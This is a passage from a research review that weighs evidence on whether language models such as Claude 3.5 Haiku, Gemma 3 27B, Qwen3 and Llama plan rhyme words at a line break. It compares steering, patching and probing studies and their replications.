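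The researchers then injected "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After a first line ending in "gentle light", for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which breaks the rhyme. This is hard to explain if the line break only stores the sound of the previous line.

Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they investigated. They say that the transcoder may have missed the features in the other half, or that the model may not always plan. The 70% figure doesn't show which explanation is right, because it measures how often Haiku ends the line with an injected word, not how often it chooses a word in advance without one. They also describe their case studies as selected successes, which show that a mechanism operates in some contexts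 but not how common it is.

### Where open models keep the rhyme

Because Haiku is a closed model, other groups turned to open ones. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 open models from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They used steering, which doesn't require a transcoder. For a pair of rhyme sounds such as "-ick" and "-ain", they averaged a model's activations over 85 first lines ending in each sound. They multiplied the difference between the two averages by 1.5 and added the result at one position in one layer while the model processed a new first line.

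In one example, the first line ended in "reddish brick". Without intervention, Gemma 2 9B wrote that the house had stood for years "enduring every trick". With the "-ain" direction added, it wrote "enduring sun and rain" instead.

Steering at the last word of the first line worked in every model, usually in the early layers. Steering at the line break had a strong effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is universal and present in models with as few as a billion parameters.

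The success at the last word is weaker evidence of planning than it may seem. In the earliest layers, the activation at "brick" contains little more than the word itself, so changing it is much like changing the prompt. A model that improvised, using the first line only when producing the rhyme, would respond in much the same way.

Maar and colleagues therefore also tested whether the rhyme had affected the middle of the line. They gave each model second lines it had written, without the first line or the final word, and had it supply the final word again. In every model, this word had the original rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words must already have made that rhyme more likely. In lines written under steering, the effect was about as strong for the rhyme they were steered towards. This is better evidence of planning, although a direction averaged from lines ending in words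 like "night" and "light" could reflect some of their subject matter as well as their sound.

In *Where's the Plan?* (May 2026), Ma and Rui compared what a probe can read at the line break with what the model uses there. They studied 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, the largest with 70 billion parameters. They trained probes to predict the rhyme word, about eight tokens later. On ordinary text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies. On couplets they did much better, and in the largest model of each family the line break was clearly more informative than the position after it.

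For patching, Ma and Rui used five pairs of lines that differed only in the last word, such as "a sudden sense of fright" and "a sudden sense of fear". They copied the activation at the line break from the "fear" run into the "fright" run and checked whether the next line rhymed with "fear". They generated 20 lines for each pair.

Gemma 3 27B was the only model in which this worked. Its rate of new rhymes peaked at 0.63 in layer 33, with a 95% interval of 0.48 to 0.78. Patching the last word was highly effective in early layers but lost most of its effect around layer 30, just as patching the line break began to work. In the largest Qwen and Llama models, the last word remained effective in every layer and the line break never was. The contrast is just as clear when all layers are patched at once:

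| Model | New rhyme after patching the last word | New rhyme after patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |

Ma and Rui traced most of the effect in Gemma 3 27B to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30, which move information from the last word to the line break. Patching only the route through these heads produced the new rhyme in 57% of lines, while patching random sets of heads never did.

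### Writing towards the rhyme

A model might represent the coming rhyme without preparing for it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) therefore sets two requirements for planning. An internal representation must cause the model to produce the later word (forward planning), and it must also shape the preceding words to fit that word (backward planning). Ameisen works at Anthropic and also co-wrote the original study.

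The experiments began with simple tasks in Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. For instance, to complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it reaches "accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a", and only the 14-billion-parameter model reliably chose "an" where it was right. Features for the coming noun were active before the model produced the article. Setting them to zero made a correct "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five made "an" more likely in cases the model had been getting wrong.

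Hanna and Ameisen's results on couplets were much weaker. They suppressed the rhyme features at the end of each of 985 first lines and boosted those for a different sound. The larger models then produced the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time. This is a sizeable effect, since even the 14-billion-parameter model rhymed correctly only about 60% of the time without intervention.

They then removed the last word from both the steered and the original lines and had the steered model complete them. It reached the new rhyme about equally often from both sets, so the words written under steering had not made that rhyme noticeably easier to reach.

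The circuits Hanna and Ameisen traced suggest that the model begins the second line of a couplet mostly without using information about how it will end. When the line is nearly over, features that detect this make the model attend to the end of the first line and retrieve the rhyme sound. In a few couplets, the 14-billion-parameter model seemed to prepare a short phrase, with a feature for "night" active before it wrote "in the night". But they conclude that planning several tokens ahead is rare even in this model.

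### Small models and the original figure

In the earliest follow-up, *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025), Nainani, Watts and colleagues gave the same first line about the carrot to the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B, which wrote, "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They counted a feature as planning only if it pointed to a later word and if suppressing it changed the next token, changed another token before the later word, and removed the later word. No feature for "habit" met these conditions. The features that promoted "habit" mattered only at the final step.

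The same test did find planning when the model wrote code. In a program to sort a list by the second item in each entry, a feature for "1" was active several tokens before the model needed to write it. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed that feature, the model closed the bracket without writing the "1". The test can therefore detect planning in this model, which makes the negative result for the couplet more informative. But the test required features for a particular word, so it might miss a plan that specified only a sound.

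In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (April 2026) reported replicating the original figure in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, again finding that the intervention worked at only one position. The prompt was a four-line poem missing only its last word. Jacopin suppressed features for the rhyme "-out" and injected one for "around" at each position in turn. In Gemma, the probability of "around" stayed near 0.00000005 everywhere except the last position, where it rose to 0.457. But at that position the model is about to produce the rhyme anyway, so a model that improvised would give the same graph. In a July correction, Jacopin added that intervening at the line break had no effect in these models.

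In a second paper, *Planning or Improvisation?*, published in September, Jacopin (2026) split the original finding into three claims: that the intervention works at only one position, that this position is the line break, and that features for the planned word are active there. Jacopin tested these claims on seven combinations of open models and cross-layer transcoders, using four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Only the first claim held up, and the effective position was always next to the rhyme or one token earlier.

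A model may have nothing left to plan when only the last word is missing, so Jacopin ended the prompt at a line break, steered the models at that line break, and had them write the whole last line. In Gemma 2 2B, the injected word became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples, and the rhyme hardly changed. A typical line, "Around the beach he soon found out", starts with the injected word and ends with the poem's own rhyme.

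The last experiment did not use transcoders. Jacopin took pairs of poems that were identical except for the final word of the third line, and copied the line break's entire activation at every layer from one poem into the other. Gemma 2 2B then switched to the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 of 1,260 without the patch. This difference could easily be chance (p = 0.12). The experiment was large enough to detect a switch in about 1.4% of lines. Gemma 2 2B rhymes poorly, and kept to the poem's own rhyme in only 28% of lines before any patching, but an effect like the one in Gemma 3 27B would still have been obvious.

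### Where the studies conflict

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as planning. Maar and colleagues call planning universal because steering at the last word works in every model and the middle of the line shows some influence of the rhyme. Ma and Rui reserve "planning site" for a position where patching redirects the rhyme, and they mainly ask whether the line break becomes one. For the smaller Gemma 3 models, the two groups report much the same behaviour, in which the last word controls the rhyme and the line break doesn't. They would agree about the result of patching Gemma 3 4B, but only Maar and colleagues would cite it as evidence that all models plan.

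The conflict over backward planning is more substantial. Maar and colleagues found signs of it in Qwen3 models, while Hanna and Ameisen found little, perhaps because their tests differed. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place and kept steering while the model produced the last word. The first line and the steering both push strongly towards a particular rhyme, which could hide a weak contribution from the words in between. Maar and colleagues removed the first line and stopped steering, so only those words could affect the choice of rhyme. If this explains the difference, Qwen3 models do prepare for the rhyme, but only slightly.

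The findings on small Gemma models also conflicted. Nainani and colleagues concluded that Gemma 2 2B improvises, whereas Jacopin's April paper described the same model as committing to a rhyme early. In later experiments, Jacopin found no usable plan at the line break, which largely removed the conflict.

The April paper also reported that six standard methods, including steering and patching, failed to redirect rhymes in Gemma 2 2B, although Maar and colleagues had steered rhymes in every model they tried. In September, Jacopin reran their method on three models and got mixed results. But Jacopin steered at the last token of the prompt, in one fixed layer four fifths of the way through each model. Maar and colleagues had searched every layer for the best one, and steering at the last word had worked best in early layers. The mixed results are therefore weak evidence against their findings.

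### Is the effect clear?

The effect in Haiku is large. The success rate was 70%, presumably over 50 trials (two words injected into 25 poems), which gives a 95% interval of about 56% to 81%. Few poems about the moon or the rain would end a line in "rabbit" by chance. The count may be slightly too high, since one of the listed successes for "rabbit" ends in "hare".

The figure showing that only the line break matters is weaker evidence, because it comes from a single poem. As Jacopin points out, Lindsey and colleagues also don't report how strong the intervention was or how probable the injected word was without it.

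A reviewer of Jacopin's second paper asked whether a single effective position reveals anything about rhyme. Jacopin replaced the rhyme feature with random features. In Gemma 2 2B, all ten also had their greatest effect at the final position, measured by the probability of the word each one most promotes. Any feature has the most influence right before the output, so the position of the peak in small models is weak evidence of when they choose a rhyme. The size of the peak is more informative, since no random feature raised its word's probability above 0.003, while the rhyme features reached 0.48 in Gemma and 0.85 in Llama.

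This explanation doesn't directly apply to Haiku, where the effective position was several tokens before the rhyme. Injecting random features at each position in Haiku would show whether the line break matters specifically for planned words or whether any feature injected there has a large effect.

The small models also show how exact numbers can mislead. In one Qwen3 model, steering made the injected word 33,860 times more likely, but its probability was still below 1%. In the whole-line experiment on Gemma 2 2B, steering raised the number of lines ending in the injected rhyme from 21 to 38 out of 720. The increase looks like modest support for planning, but the count includes lines that open with "Around" and later repeat the word. When Jacopin excluded every line containing the injected word, 17 such endings remained without steering and none with it.

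### Has anyone replicated it?

The best-replicated result is for Gemma 3 27B, not Haiku. Two teams, using different prompts and different main methods, found that intervening at the model's line break changes the rhyme. Both found little or no effect in Qwen3 and Llama. When Ma and Rui repeated their comparison using steering in the style of Maar and colleagues, Gemma 3 27B produced the new rhyme 85% to 95% of the time. The strength of the effect under patching is less certain, because the rates ranged from 40% to 90% across the five pairs of prompts.

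Even this result replicates only part of the original. Lindsey and colleagues say that Haiku settles on a particular word, whereas the experiments on Gemma mostly changed the rhyme sound. Maar and colleagues did try to steer Gemma towards either "light" or "night", but they could change the chosen word's probability by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B. They suggest that planning for specific words may appear only in larger models. That is possible, but no one has shown such planning in an open model writing couplets.

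Jacopin presents the September results as limiting the claim's scope, not refuting it. Jacopin's transcoder features were also of a different kind from those of Lindsey and colleagues, who found theirs by tracing back from a completed rhyme. Jacopin searched for features that directly promote a rhyming word. This method tends to find features that act just before the output, so it could miss the kind that Lindsey and colleagues found. The patching experiment doesn't have this weakness, but Jacopin ran it only on Gemma 2 2B.

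Jacopin's replication work needed checking too. An early analysis read activations from the wrong point in the network and reported three rhyme features as active when their true values were exactly zero. None of the steering results depended on this. Jacopin also submitted an early version of the whole-line experiment to the BlackboxNLP reproducibility track. It used only 20 lines per condition, too few to detect an effect that occurred in less than about 40% of lines. Reviewers asked what size of effect it could detect, and the larger rerun then showed that the injected word was moving to the start of the line.

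### Do different methods agree?

In the largest Qwen3 and Llama models, the rhyme is readable at the line break but patching there has almost no effect, much as number stays readable in BERT's later layers after the model has apparently stopped using it. The activation at the line break can carry the rhyme through attention to the word just before it, even if no later step uses it from there. Jacopin found something similar in Gemma 2 2B, where the activation at the line break differed between the two poems in each pair but had almost no influence on the rhyme.

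For Gemma 3 27B, patching and steering give the same result, but both insert an altered activation at the line break, so both could mislead for the same reason, such as the dormant pathways described earlier. Ma and Rui acknowledge that the information at the line break might affect the rhyme only when an experimenter inserts it.

In another experiment on Gemma 3 27B, Maar and colleagues did not edit the activations but stopped later positions from attending to the line break, the last word or both. The model rhymed badly when both were blocked but still planned well when only one was. The words in the middle of the line favoured the rhyme most when neither was blocked. The model therefore seems to make some use of the line break normally, but it can plan well without it.

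This also exposes a gap in the evidence about Haiku. Maar and colleagues point out that Lindsey and colleagues did not analyse the activations at the last word of the first line, although their graph includes features there. The position test moved features for whole words between positions, so it could easily miss a second route that carries only the sound from "grab it" to the end of the next line.

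Another method supports the original finding in Claude. A natural language autoencoder describes an activation in words and then rebuilds the activation from the description. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), the description at the line break described an intention to end the line on "rabbit". Researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, rebuilt an activation from each version, and steered the model with the difference between the two. The model then ended the line on "mouse" about half the time.

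This is useful because the method doesn't rely on transcoder features, and the result again concerns a particular word that doesn't rhyme. But it is another intervention at the same position, so it shares some possible faults with the original. The same work also examined early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which suggests that the researchers had access to Anthropic's models, so it isn't a check by outsiders who can choose their own experiments.

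### Is planning plausible because poets do it?

People who write rhyming verse often choose the rhyme word first and then look for a line that leads up to it. This makes the account of the rabbit easy to follow, and the researchers' wording encourages the comparison with people. Lindsey and colleagues write that the model "reasons backwards" from the planned word, and Maar and colleagues introduce their study by describing how people plan what they are about to say. It is reasonable to suspect that the resemblance helped the finding win acceptance, though nobody has measured its effect.

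Lindsey and colleagues can't have started by assuming that the model planned its rhymes, since they expected it to improvise. That expectation was also based on plausibility, because models learn to predict one token at a time. They were willing to abandon it, which makes it less likely that they interpreted the evidence wishfully, but readers who found planning more natural could still do so.

The planning account made one risky prediction. If the features at the line break set a target for the whole line, injecting a word that doesn't rhyme should produce a sensible line that ends on that word. An improvising model would be unlikely to produce such a line, but Haiku usually did. In the small models, the same kind of intervention put the word at the start of the line, so the outcome in Haiku wasn't inevitable.

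The comparison with poets is a poor guide to other models because it suggests that any competent rhymer must choose a word before starting the line. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B complete couplets while taking the rhyme from the first line's last word throughout. Hanna and Ameisen traced a workable alternative to planning in smaller Qwen3 models, which mostly look back for the sound near the end of the line. Few people would describe writing verse that way, but it suits a network that can attend to any earlier word without extra computation.

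The known facts about training don't settle which of the two accounts is right. Later predictions can use activations at the line break, so training can reward a model for storing something useful there. But Hanna and Ameisen suggest that backward planning is hard to learn. During training, a model always receives the correct previous words, even when it would have chosen worse ones, so there may be little pressure on it to prepare for a rhyme.

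The word "planning" also suggests more than the experiments established. A person with a plan can usually compare alternatives and revise the plan if it isn't working. Lindsey and colleagues found two candidate words active at once and showed that changing their features changes the line. These results support a narrower description, in which an early representation of a word makes that word and a suitable lead-up to it more likely.

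### What is settled

| Claim | Tests that matter most | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| In the largest open models tested, the coming rhyme is readable at the line break | Clarity, replication | Well supported in three families |
| Changing the activation at the line break changes the rhyme in Gemma 3 27B | Clarity, replication, agreement | Well supported, though the size of the effect is uncertain |
| Gemma 3 27B uses the line break when nobody intervenes | Agreement | Probably, but the last word can also do the job |
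| Gemma 2 2B relies on the line break for its rhymes | Clarity, agreement | Evidence against |
| The coming rhyme shapes the middle of the line in open models | Replication, agreement | Some support, with conflicting results for Qwen3 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses a word at the line break and writes towards it | Clarity, replication, plausibility | Likely in some poems, but unchecked from outside |
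| Language models in general choose their rhymes at the line break | Replication | False |

Two conclusions are unlikely to change, and neither depends on how planning is defined. A rhyme can be readable at a position that the model doesn't use to produce it, and models that rhyme well can use different positions.

What Haiku does is less certain. The interventions are striking, but one company chose the model, trained the transcoder and selected the main example. Without releasing the model, Anthropic could strengthen the claim by running Jacopin's patching experiment on Haiku with many pairs of poems, testing the last word as well as the line break. If patching the line break alone changed the rhyme in most pairs, the result would no longer depend on the transcoder. If it rarely did, the injected words might be making Haiku do something it can do but seldom does without intervention.

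It is also unclear why some models use the line break and others don't. Hanna and Ameisen found that planning grows with size within the Qwen3 family, and Jacopin mentions scale as one possible reason for the negative results in small models. But size can't be the whole explanation, because steering at the line break works in Gemma 2 9B, while patching there fails in Llama 3.1 70B, which is nearly eight times as large. Ma and Rui leave open whether Gemma 3 27B differs because of its architecture or its training.
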